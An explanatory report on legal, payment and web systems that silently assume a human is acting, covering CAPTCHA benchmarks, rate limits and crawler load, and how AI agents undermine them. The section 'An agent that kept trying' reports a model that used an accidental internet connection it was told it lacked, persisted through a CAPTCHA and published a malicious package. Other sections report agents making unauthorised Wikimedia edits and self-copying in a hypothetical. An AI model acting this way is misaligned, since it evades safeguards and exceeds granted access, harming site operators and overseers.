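# Hidden assumptions of human presence in legal, financial and software systems

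## What does it mean for a system to assume that a person is acting?

Many legal rules, payment checks and websites work only because a person performs the act in question. A signature is evidence of agreement because a person had to stop and write it. A limit of four concert tickets per customer spreads the tickets around because a customer has one name and, at most, a few bank cards. A rule or system has an *assumption of human presence* if it does its job only when a person acts. Usually nobody wrote this assumption down. Simple programs have made such assumptions less reliable for decades, and AI agents, which can browse, compare, buy and write on someone's instruction, now affect many more of them at once.

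The conditions go unwritten because for a long time nobody needs to write them. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of structural constraint in privacy law. Explicit constraints, such as fences, are built to keep others out. Latent constraints are by-products of what current technology makes difficult. Onlookers cannot see into a closed bag from a distance, so no legislature has to forbid it. Society relies on that difficulty much as it would on a statute, often without noticing, and when a cheap device removes the difficulty, no law is in place to do the same job. Surden had radio tags in mind, but expected the same pattern in other fields, including intellectual property. Human slowness and human bodies fit the description of latent constraints well, because they limit what one buyer can do and nobody designed them for that purpose.

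### Agents, bots and principals

A *bot* is any program that acts automatically online, even a short script that reloads a page every second. An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as browsing or buying, with little or no human review of each step. These terms have no sharp boundaries. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, reports that no definition is widely accepted and instead uses a loose combination of properties. These include being able to reach a goal without exact instructions on how, affecting the world with little human mediation, and behaving as though pursuing an objective. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, distinguishes agents from ordinary software by what the user specifies. A user of ordinary software orders each operation, such as opening a page or pressing a button,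 while a user of an agent names a result, such as moving the afternoon's meetings around a dentist's appointment, and the software picks the steps.

Agents are harder to predict than older rule-based programs. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, contrasts today's models with those programs, whose developers wrote the rules and which gave the same output for the same input. Agents also differ in how much they do alone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades them upward from systems that automate a single task, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the definitions, notes that most are not fully autonomous. So a person is usually still behind what an agent does, though perhaps only indirectly.

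The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *developer* builds the AI system and the *deployer* puts it to use. *Attribution* is the legal step of treating a machine's act as the act of a particular person or company.

Lawyers used the word "agent" before computer scientists did, and meant something narrower by it. In US law, Cheong and colleagues explain, agency arises when a principal shows that another person is to act for them, that person consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and care, among other duties. In most settings, an AI agent is not a legal agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that both fields address the problem of incomplete instructions. Computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the third parties with whom an agent deals.

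### One ticket, bought twice

Suppose a woman wants to buy concert tickets, which go on sale at ten in the morning with a limit of four per customer. She waits in an online queue, passes a CAPTCHA (an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), chooses two seats, ticks a box to accept the terms and pays by card. For the band's next tour, she tells an AI agent to get two decent seats for under £80 each, and goes to work. The Law Commission describes a similar agent, which splits "book a holiday" into choosing a place, finding a hotel and buying the flights, and which may negotiate the room price with the hotel's own agent. The ticket site receives what looks like the same order both times, but its designers could rely on seven things about the first buyer that may not be true of the second.

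A system that assumes a person is acting also assumes that the person is in one place, waiting in only one queue at a time. A login from a second continent a minute after the first would suggest theft. Software isn't tied to one location in this way. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a single conversation with a language model can move between computer chips around the world. A person's AI agent may connect from a data centre in a country that person has never visited, and hold a place in several queues at once.

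A ticket seller who allows ten minutes for checkout assumes that the buyer works at human pace and takes a minute or so to read a seat map. An agent can compare the free seats about as fast as the site sends the data. Pace also matters on the seller's side if staff review suspicious orders by hand. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, makes the general point that human organisations have limited capacity to enforce legal rules, so they detect only some of the violations.

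Queuing for a ticket also took up the buyer's own time. People tend to queue only for concerts they want to attend, so the seller learns who is keen without asking. This fails when an agent queues for her, even if it is slowed to human speed, because she can spend the hour at work. She could send it to queue for every concert in town and decide later which ones to attend.

The system also assumes that the person is paying attention. The box beside the terms lets the seller argue that the buyer had a chance to read them. Hardly anyone reads them, so this assumption was weak even before agents. In *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, The Regulatory Review's survey of the legal debate, Christoph Busch warns that European disclosure rules rely on a person weighing product information, and that this fails when an agent does the buying. The agent may process every line of the terms, but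 the buyer learns nothing from them unless the agent passes something on.

When she pressed the button herself, she knowingly and intentionally bought row F at the price shown. When the agent buys for her, she intends to buy two decent seats and has never heard of row F. The difference is harmless if the purchase is honest, but it can matter if the agent claims a student discount to which she has no right. Most criminal offences and some civil claims require a particular state of mind. The Law Commission stresses that the test is what the relevant person knew, regardless of what the software was doing, and she knew nothing about the discount claim. The choice of seats may also reflect more than her wishes. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which the majority recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

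The four-ticket limit works only if identities are hard to multiply. Arbel and colleagues write that AI systems can copy, split, merge and vanish at will. In their opening story, set in 2030, a householder approves one request to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, and three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say how many actors there were. A ticket seller would have the same trouble counting agents but could count bank cards instead, because copying an agent does not copy the card.

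Finally, she had something to lose. A buyer who cheats the seller risks her account, her money and, in a bad case, prosecution. Cheong and colleagues argue that liability cannot deter agents, because agents have no assets, reputation or freedom at stake. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a competent agent will avoid conduct if the sanction for it would set back the agent's goals, provided the law can identify the right agent to sanction. Kolt sees practical problems with this. Developers may be reluctant to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and an agent's motives may differ so much from a person's that the threat has no effect. The debate has little practical bearing on a program that buys two tickets and shuts down. Any deterrent has to reach the woman who sent it or the company that built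 it, so somebody must be able to connect the act to them. Arbel and colleagues call this connection "thin" identity, and proposals for registering agents try to supply it.

### Four outcomes

When one of these properties is missing, the effect depends on the rule's purpose. The ticket sale can go wrong in four ways.

- The check no longer separates people from software. The agent gets past the CAPTCHA and the queue, and the seller cannot tell its visit from hers.
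- The act no longer shows what the seller took it to show. The order and the money are real, but an hour in the queue is no sign of enthusiasm, and a ticked box is no sign that a person saw the terms.
- A duty finds no person to rest on. The buyer did not know about the false discount claim, the developer perhaps could not have foreseen it, and software cannot owe anybody anything.
- The rule shuts out an agent that a person legitimately sent. The site blocks all automation, and a woman who wanted two seats for herself, and happened to be at work at ten, gets none.

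Fixing one problem can make another worse. A stricter CAPTCHA keeps out more software, including hers. Surden observed that structural constraints block harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct. Tests for humanity have the same fault, because they sort visitors by whether a human is at the keyboard, while the seller mostly cares whether somebody is hoarding tickets.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme form of missing responsibility, in which no principal stands behind an agent. Current doctrine traces harm to a principal who has obligations and from whom a victim can seek recourse. An agent may have no such principal because someone set it up to act on its own behalf, or because it is still running after the person who started it has died. The more common problem is probably that several parties contributed to the harm, such as a data supplier, a model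 developer, an app maker and a user, and each can blame another. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases where no person or company is liable, and adds that autonomous systems make such gaps possible but not certain.

### Has the law absorbed this before?

Lawyers disagree about how new this is. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that it is new. When the law asks who had authority, who consented or who was careless, it expects the answer to be a person, and a company could usually account for a decision by naming whoever had signed it off. When no person takes the decisive step, it becomes unclear who exercised judgement. They also argue that harm usually comes from a combination of poor data, excessive authority and vague instructions rather than from one defective part. Christina Lee, another scholar in The Regulatory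 Review's survey, adds that agency law has no category for a developer who continues to influence an agent out of the user's sight, whom Lee calls the "shadow principal".

The opposing view is that existing law can accommodate automated systems, as it has other nonhuman actors. Companies have neither bodies nor minds, yet they own property, make contracts and pay damages. Vending machines have long sold things with no clerk present, and US electronic-contract statutes use the term "electronic agent" for programs that act without human review at the time. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026, takes a similar view of AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce identified unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control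 as distinctive sources of legal uncertainty, but concluded that contract, negligence and other existing principles are generally adequate. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Maarten Herbosch, whose work also appears in The Regulatory Review's survey, calls the belief that AI is uniquely disruptive "technological exceptionalism" and compares AI's causation problems to those that medical malpractice law already handles.

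Both camps can cite the Court of Appeal's decision in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970) as support for their view. In 1964, Francis Thornton drove up to an automatic car park with no attendant. A light turned from red to green, a machine issued a ticket and he drove in. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded liability for injury to customers. He was severely injured in an accident when he came back for his car, and the company relied on that condition.

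Older cases about railway and cloakroom tickets held that a customer who kept a ticket without objecting had accepted the company's terms. Lord Denning, the presiding judge, said these cases assumed that the customer could refuse the ticket and ask for the money back. He considered this a fiction even with a clerk at the counter, because "no customer in a thousand" read the conditions. The assumption could not hold for a machine, since the driver might "protest to the machine, even swear at it", and would get nowhere. Denning therefore held that the notice at the entrance was the offer and that Thornton accepted it when his car turned the light green, so the words on the ticket came too late. Sir Gordon Willmer thought the machine distinguished the case, because a "human hand" had offered the ticket in all the earlier cases put to the court. Lord Justice Megaw left the moment of contract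 open, and found for Thornton because the company had not fairly drawn so unusual a condition to his notice in time.

So offer and acceptance still applied, on the same basis as before. The theory of the ticket cases had assumed a clerk, and Denning changed the moment at which the contract was formed because the clerk was gone. He added that the company would lose even if the machine were "a booking clerk in disguise", because the old cases bound a customer only if they knew of the condition or had reasonable notice of it, and the company had shown neither.

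Shoe Lane is a limited precedent for buying agents. The machine in that case acted for the seller and did one fixed thing, and the court could ask what a human customer had seen, whereas a buying agent acts for the customer and chooses its own steps. Companies are also an imperfect parallel. The Law Commission notes that a company is generally guilty of an offence only if the law can attribute a natural person's acts and state of mind to it, or if a special provision applies. When an agent acts without human review, there may be no guilty state of mind to attribute.

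The taskforce also did not promise that somebody always pays. Its statement concerns private law and unintended harm. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies to AI mainly when it is part of a physical product. Elsewhere, if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in words quoted by Freshfields. Whether that is a gap is partly a policy question, since people and companies also cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable.

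The case for absorption looks the stronger of the two on contract and compensation, because a court needs to find a suitable person and there usually is one. It is much weaker for technical checks. Denning could move the moment of contract from the ticket to the traffic light once the facts had changed, but a queue page or a four-ticket limit applies the test its designers wrote, to people and agents alike, until somebody rewrites it.

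## Can websites still tell people from software?

The first check on the ticket site was the CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. Von Ahn and colleagues set out the idea in 2003. A computer sets a task, marks the answer, and admits whoever gets it right. A CAPTCHA checks for human presence, which most systems take for granted, but it also makes a hidden assumption that the task will stay hard for programs.

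Many of the older puzzles no longer tell people from software. Websites increasingly also score how a visitor behaves. This seems to work better against AI agents, but most of the published figures come from companies that sell the scoring.

### From distorted letters to a toll

Each generation of CAPTCHA puzzles has relied on a guess about what only people could do, and each guess has eventually proved wrong. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this history as an arms race. The first CAPTCHAs showed warped text that defeated software designed to read printed letters. Neural networks then learned to read it better than people do, so websites asked visitors to pick out objects in photographs instead. Image models learned to do that too. Firms such as Arkose Labs introduced small games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons, but models that handle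 both pictures and text now solve many of those games.

A CAPTCHA can be useful even if it can be bypassed. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic: the task is easy for a person but expensive for software, which makes it expensive to register accounts or copy pages at machine speed. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security college SANS.edu, reasoned this way when he chose a CAPTCHA for a site where automated visitors kept downloading the data. He concedes that people can often bypass CAPTCHAs, and asks only that doing so cost more than the data are worth. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, similarly argues that they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down.

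If one attempt at a CAPTCHA costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average, and the attack is profitable only if a success is worth more than that. Suppose an attempt costs a penny and agents fail the puzzle 99 times in 100. Each pass then costs £1 on average. A spammer whose fake accounts earn a few pence each would lose money, but the cost would hardly matter to a tout who resells concert seats at a £50 profit. Attackers can also hire people to solve the puzzles, which a CAPTCHA can't prevent because the solvers are human. A pass therefore never has to cost much more than a few seconds of somebody's wages.

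Liu and colleagues want a much stricter standard. They write that even a 50% pass rate is a critical failure and that machines must almost never succeed, because a single breach can expose sensitive data. If one entry can do the harm, they are right about the pass rate, but a CAPTCHA is then the wrong defense, since a human thief would pass it too. For fake accounts, spam and scraping, where the harm grows with volume, the cost per pass seems the better measure.

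### How often do agents solve the puzzles?

Three tests give very different answers, from under 10% to 90%.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports a test of three models from 2025 on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, a puzzle that real websites use. The visitor sees a grid of pictures and must select, for example, every square with a motorcycle in it. Roundtable, which sells human verification, had the models operate a browser on Google's demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. There were only 75 trials, so if each model had 25, Sonnet beat Gemini by a single trial.

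A trial allowed up to five puzzles, and the agents often took more. Their success on any one puzzle was much lower than their success per trial. Sonnet solved 47% of the fixed grids, 21% of the grids that load new pictures as the visitor clicks, and none of the grids in which one object spreads over several squares. The testers found this last kind the easiest. With five independent tries, a program that solves one puzzle in six will get through about 60% of the time. GPT-5 did worst largely because it reasoned for too long, selecting and unselecting the same square until the puzzle timed out.

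Liu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models and found the older puzzles close to useless. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved an animal-selection puzzle every time, and models solved a harder one called Bingo in 80 to 90% of attempts. The researchers then designed 27 new types of puzzle around tasks that agents do badly, such as interpreting shadows and reflections, combining clues that appear at different moments, keeping a running count, and dragging an object to an exact spot. On a set of 519 of these puzzles, agents' first-attempt success rate fell below 10%, while people solved nearly all of them quickly. Longer reasoning rarely helped. In one jigsaw-like puzzle, the agent looked at the right part of the screen but pressed the submit button without dragging a piece.

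The models scored low partly because the researchers kept the types of puzzle that models failed and people could solve in trials. The result shows that someone who sets out to build such puzzles still can. It is weak evidence about how long the puzzles would keep working once attackers had a reason to try to beat them, and it is no evidence about the CAPTCHAs that sites use now.

The benchmark *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. The table shows the average success rate across all ten types, and the rates for three of them, on uncluttered pages where only the final answer counted.

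| Model | Average | Typing out text | Restoring tiles | Icons in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 100% | 96.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 100% | 53.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 100% | 36.5% | 25.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 97.8% | 15.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 100% | 0% | 22.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 42.3% | 0% | 4.3% |
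| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 55.8% | 0% | 0% |

Text puzzles no longer stop the leading models. Results on other puzzles vary too much to say in general whether AI can solve CAPTCHAs. On the same tile puzzle, Opus 4.6 scored 96.5% and Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, scored zero. But an attacker can pick the best model for each puzzle, so the highest score matters most to a site.

Scores fell when Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzle with distracting page content, and fell further when they checked how the agent had reached its answer. In that version, a correct answer counts only if the recorded clicks and drags are consistent with solving the puzzle, so the agent gets no credit for a guess or for an answer that appears without the actions needed to produce it.

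Most of the disagreement between the three tests comes from the choice of puzzle. Liu and colleagues' new puzzles are ones that agents were already failing, reCAPTCHA v2 is a commercial product, and HLL recreates common types on simulated pages. The tests also used different models and allowed different numbers of tries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so the scores are better treated as minimums. However, demonstration pages and simulations lack some of the defences of a commercial site, which may refuse a visitor even if they solve the puzzle. A reasonable guess is that recognition puzzles alone no longer stop leading models, but that puzzles based on dragging, timing or memory still stop many of them.

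### An agent that kept trying

Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that met such defences on the live internet during a hacking exercise with the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The agent decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and needed an account to do so.

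*AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that a CAPTCHA required for registration stumped the agent. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the struggle fills hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. Both accounts make the CAPTCHA sound more effective than it was, because the agent eventually registered and published its package. By Anthropic's timeline, the agent had settled on its plan by about action 70 and published at around action 1,400. It spent some of the actions in between finding an email address and a phone number, so the CAPTCHA did not cause all of the delay. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and PyPI removed it within an hour.

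The agent took about 1,300 actions to get past the defences. Almost any person would have given up long before that, and CAPTCHAs rely on this, although nobody designed them to. An agent can keep going until its budget or session runs out. The removal worked differently, because PyPI can take down a harmful package whether a person or a program uploaded it.

Early on, the agent noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet", and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* notes that many other AI agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, although most could easily solve them when they did try. Those agents treat a CAPTCHA as an instruction to stay out, presumably because their developers trained them to. This is useful to websites, but it blocks a shopper's well-behaved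 assistant and does not stop an agent built to ignore the instruction.

### Scoring the visitor's behaviour

Because puzzles become less effective over time, many sites also use a method that most visitors never see. IT Brew (2025) describes a move toward systems that check mouse movements, typing speed and the reputation of the visitor's network address. The site combines such signals to judge whether the visitor is a person, and may show a puzzle only when the result is uncertain.

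Some of these signals describe which browser a device runs, how the device is set up and where it connects from. They work well against simple scripts, which often use a fake browser or none, but less well against AI agents. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise such agents, explains that browsing agents use real browsers and do things that people normally do, so the conventional signals look ordinary. It concludes that reliable detection depends on behaviour, meaning how the visitor types, clicks and moves around the page.

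Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. Turing proposed judging a machine by its output, and a puzzle CAPTCHA does the same when it marks the answer. Once a model gives the same answers as a person, the remaining difference is in how it reaches them. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* applies this to the picture grids, where a model can find the traffic lights but does so differently from people. Three of the academic paper's four authors work at Roundtable, so the theory and the product come largely from the same people. That doesn't make the theory wrong, and HLL's lower scores under process checks are consistent with it.

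Roundtable's benchmark compared five invisible detection systems, including its own, Proof of Human. The testers ran traditional scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents through five ordinary web tasks, such as a sign-up form and a product review. Each system faced 150 automated sessions, ten for each combination of task and visitor type. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's product came first, followed by Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, which also look at behaviour. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which rely mainly on device and network signals, came last.

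These totals mix the three kinds of visitor, which makes them hard to apply to AI agents. A system that caught every traditional script and nothing else would score 33%. The mix may also explain why Turnstile did badly here while Ullrich, who chose it for the data site, found that it works "well enough". Plain download scripts are much easier to detect than agents in real browsers. Roundtable's article *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* states flatly that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers, and uses OpenAI's Operator agent as an example. Yet reCAPTCHA v3 was among the better systems in Roundtable's own benchmark, so its failure to detect one agent is weak evidence about its overall detection rate.

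A more recent vendor test found far lower detection rates for competing tools. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Resemble AI ran six existing tools against agents disguised as people. None caught more than 14.8%, while Resemble AI's own product, RAD-S1, caught at least 98.8%. As in Roundtable's test, the vendor's own product performed best. Roundtable had used off-the-shelf bots in their default settings and warned that a determined attacker could do better, so lower detection rates against disguised agents are believable. The exact figures are less believable because Resemble AI gave no sample size.

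Neither vendor measured how often its system mistakes a person for a program, and a detection rate means little without that number. A system that blocked everybody would catch 100% of programs. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 visitors are programs, and its detector blocks 87 of them but also blocks one person in twenty. It then blocks 45 people, about a third of all the visitors it blocks. If only 10 of the 1,000 visitors were programs, the same detector would block about 50 people and 9 programs.

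Site owners can't easily measure how much of their own traffic comes from bots. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern. An agent that passes for a person is counted as a person. Published figures for bot traffic therefore probably miss the most human-like agents, and a site with a poor detector may conclude that it has hardly any bots.

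### What the tests cost people

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, serves 7.6 billion challenges a day (*The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, 2026). If one in a hundred of these delayed a person by five seconds, people would lose more than 100,000 hours a day. Websites lose business too. The United Nations University cites a case study in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after invisible spam detection replaced its CAPTCHA. Unless the new method also let in more spam, the CAPTCHA had been turning away a quarter of the people who would otherwise have signed up. One form is weak evidence about the whole web, but a loss this large is enough to explain why a business might accept some bots rather than use a CAPTCHA.

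Many sites seem to have made that choice, or never considered the matter. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey in which the security firm DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 websites, and 65.3% let all ten in. DataDome sells bot protection and gains from an alarming figure, but the test is simple and the sample is large. The limits of detection technology hardly matter at these sites, since they did not stop even the test bots.

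Invisible scoring collects information about people instead of asking them to solve puzzles. UNU lists browsing history among the data that Google's reCAPTCHA collects. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is trying to avoid both the puzzles and the data collection by working with browser makers on a protocol for handling bot traffic without CAPTCHAs.

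These tests probably harm disabled people most, because every test assumes that humans have certain abilities. A blind visitor cannot pick motorcycles out of a photograph. Cloudflare says it used AAA standards, the strictest level of the web accessibility guidelines, to redesign its challenge pages, which should make them easier to read and operate. But newer puzzle designs work against accessibility. Liu and colleagues' new types depend on perceiving depth, shadow and motion, remembering a count, and dragging accurately. Agents do these things badly, but so may people with poor sight, a memory impairment or a tremor. Their small study of human solvers reported high success rates, but an average can be high even when one group fails every time.

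Behaviour scoring can also block disabled people. Someone who dictates text or uses a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, may produce no mouse movements and enter text in even bursts. A detector trained on typical users could easily mistake them for a bot, and a vendor that doesn't measure errors on human visitors would not find out. Some disabled people will also want an AI agent to fill in forms for them, and a detector that correctly identifies the agent will block them too.

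## What happens to limits that relied on human slowness and effort?

A website that can't tell people from software can still set a *rate limit*. This caps how many actions one account, address or person may take in a given time, such as 60 page requests a minute or four tickets per sale. But it assumes that one visitor can't easily appear to be many.

Many other procedures, such as sending letters to a government agency or applying for jobs, have no cap because the writing used to take long enough to keep the numbers down. AI models remove most of that effort, and some institutions now receive more than their staff can read.

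### Four tickets each, but how many buyers?

The maximum total a rate limit allows is its cap multiplied by the number of identities. If a seller caps sales at four tickets per account, an ordinary fan with one account can buy four and a tout with 500 accounts can buy 2,000. The tout can raise that total by opening more accounts, even if the seller keeps the cap at four.

A tout will keep adding accounts until the next one costs more than it earns. Suppose each ticket resells at a £50 profit and sales are capped at four tickets per account, so each account earns £200. If a new account needs only a new email address, the cap hardly restrains anyone willing to cheat. If it needs a bank card in a different name, it may cost more than £200, in which case the cap works. Cutting the cap to two tickets halves what each account earns, but this helps only if accounts cost something to obtain.

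Even perfect identity checks would not make the queue work as it used to. Suppose 50,000 fans each send one AI agent at ten o'clock, and every agent stays within the limit. The tickets sell out in seconds without any cheating, and fans who came to the site themselves get nothing. The seller could remove the advantage of speed by drawing lots among everyone who registers, but that would make identities more valuable, because each extra account would be another entry in the draw.

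Ticket touts used simple bots long before AI agents existed. In 2016 the United States passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which forbids people to get around the technical controls that enforce a seller's posted ticket limits. The Federal Trade Commission brought the first cases under the Act in January 2021 against three New York brokers, alleging that they had used automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets and made millions of dollars reselling them. The proposed settlement set penalties of more than $31 million, but the brokers could not afford that and had to pay only $3.7 million. If they did make millions, the payment may have recovered little more than their profit.

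In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, accusing it of exceeding ticket purchase limits for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025) describes the suit as only the second enforcement of the BOTS Act, nine years after it passed. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, the group replied that it never used bots and that the FTC had misused a law against malicious software to target legitimate businesses.

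The Act's main prohibition covers getting around the controls by any means, with or without bots. According to PYMNTS, the complaint alleges that by 2018 Ticketmaster had flagged this broker and others for using thousands of accounts. If so, the accounts let them get around the limit, and it hardly matters whether a person or a program made the purchases. The complaint also alleges that Ticketmaster warned internally of "serious negative economic impact" if it enforced its limits more strictly. Ticketmaster is best placed to stop buyers from using many accounts, but it may not want to because it also earns money from sales to brokers.

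### What crawlers cost a public website

Most websites never needed to limit how fast visitors opened pages, because people read a page before opening the next one. Crawlers, which are bots that copy pages in bulk, don't pause to read. Website owners can list the pages crawlers may fetch in a file called robots.txt, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. The newsletter writer readprocessor notes in *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable* that some AI companies have ignored the file.

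Search engine companies had a reason to crawl sites considerately, since they sent readers to the sites they copied and wanted to keep copying them. Crawlers that collect material for AI models often send very few visitors back. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a database of charitable donors counted 35,000 page requests from Anthropic's crawlers for each visitor Anthropic sent. Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 of the site's pages a day and had never sent a visitor.

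The best measurements of the load from automated traffic come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that took the most resources to serve.

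On Mueller and colleagues' figures, a page view by a bot puts about three and a half times as much load on Wikimedia's central data centres as a page view by a person. When someone opens an article, a data centre near the reader keeps a copy for the next person who wants it. This design relies on people tending to read the same few articles at the same time, so that the nearby copy serves most of them. Crawlers read everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and requests for those pages have to travel to a central data centre. In July 2025, Wikimedia described its network as "optimized for humans" in slides presented to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards.

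Jimmy Carter's English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day after he died in December 2024. Wikimedia could handle that traffic, but many people also played a long video of his 1980 presidential debate. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues write that the foundation is equipped for such surges, but that crawlers had already taken up much of the spare capacity.

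The Wikipedia editor HaeB replied that Wikimedia was partly to blame. The foundation has long asked people who want all of Wikipedia's text to download it as a single package, which puts far less strain on the servers. But it had offered no such package of images for more than a decade, so even considerate developers had to fetch them one at a time. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every website. Both can be right, since a package would help only with crawlers whose operators look for it.

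Wikimedia's updated policy for bots, which HaeB quotes, limits media downloads to 25 megabits a second. Its image and video library held 144 million files at the time. If the average file were three megabytes, a crawler that obeyed this limit would need more than four years to copy the library. Anyone who wants the files sooner therefore has a reason to ignore the policy or pose as many visitors.

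Smaller sites have fewer defences. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Baptiste, a maintainer of the wiki for OpenWrt, free software for internet routers, described requests from a huge number of addresses in many countries and called the traffic "extremely difficult to rate-limit or block". The problem is the same as with tickets, except that the scrapers use many network addresses instead of many accounts. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) adds that some companies have responded to crawlers with lawsuits, which is not a practical option for volunteer software projects.

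Estimates of bot traffic vary widely. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) takes its figure from the data firm 51Degrees, which also found that visits by AI harvesting bots had risen by more than 60% in a year. PatronView's owner measured 214 page loads by bots for each one by a person. Both figures can be right, because a crawler's visits depend on how many pages a site has, while human visits depend on how popular it is. PatronView has 1.5 million pages and few readers. An average across the whole web is therefore a poor guide to the load on the sites that suffer most.

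AI agents can cause the same strain without collecting training data. In October 2026, Wikimedia found that OpenAI agents had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to its Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a database of facts (Muncaster, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, 2026). Wikimedia thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It also found unauthorised edits, but no sign that the agents had compromised any data. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's technology chief, complained about how much work it took to find out whose agents they were.

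### When writing was the only limit

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Tali Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

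The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign to show public support for repealing net neutrality rules. It hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them made up the responses, according to the investigators' report quoted in Common Dreams (2021). The campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. One college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million opposing the repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

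This happened years before ChatGPT, so AI did not create the weakness, but it probably makes the fakes harder to find. An investigator can group comments made from a template because they repeat one another, whereas a language model can word each comment differently.

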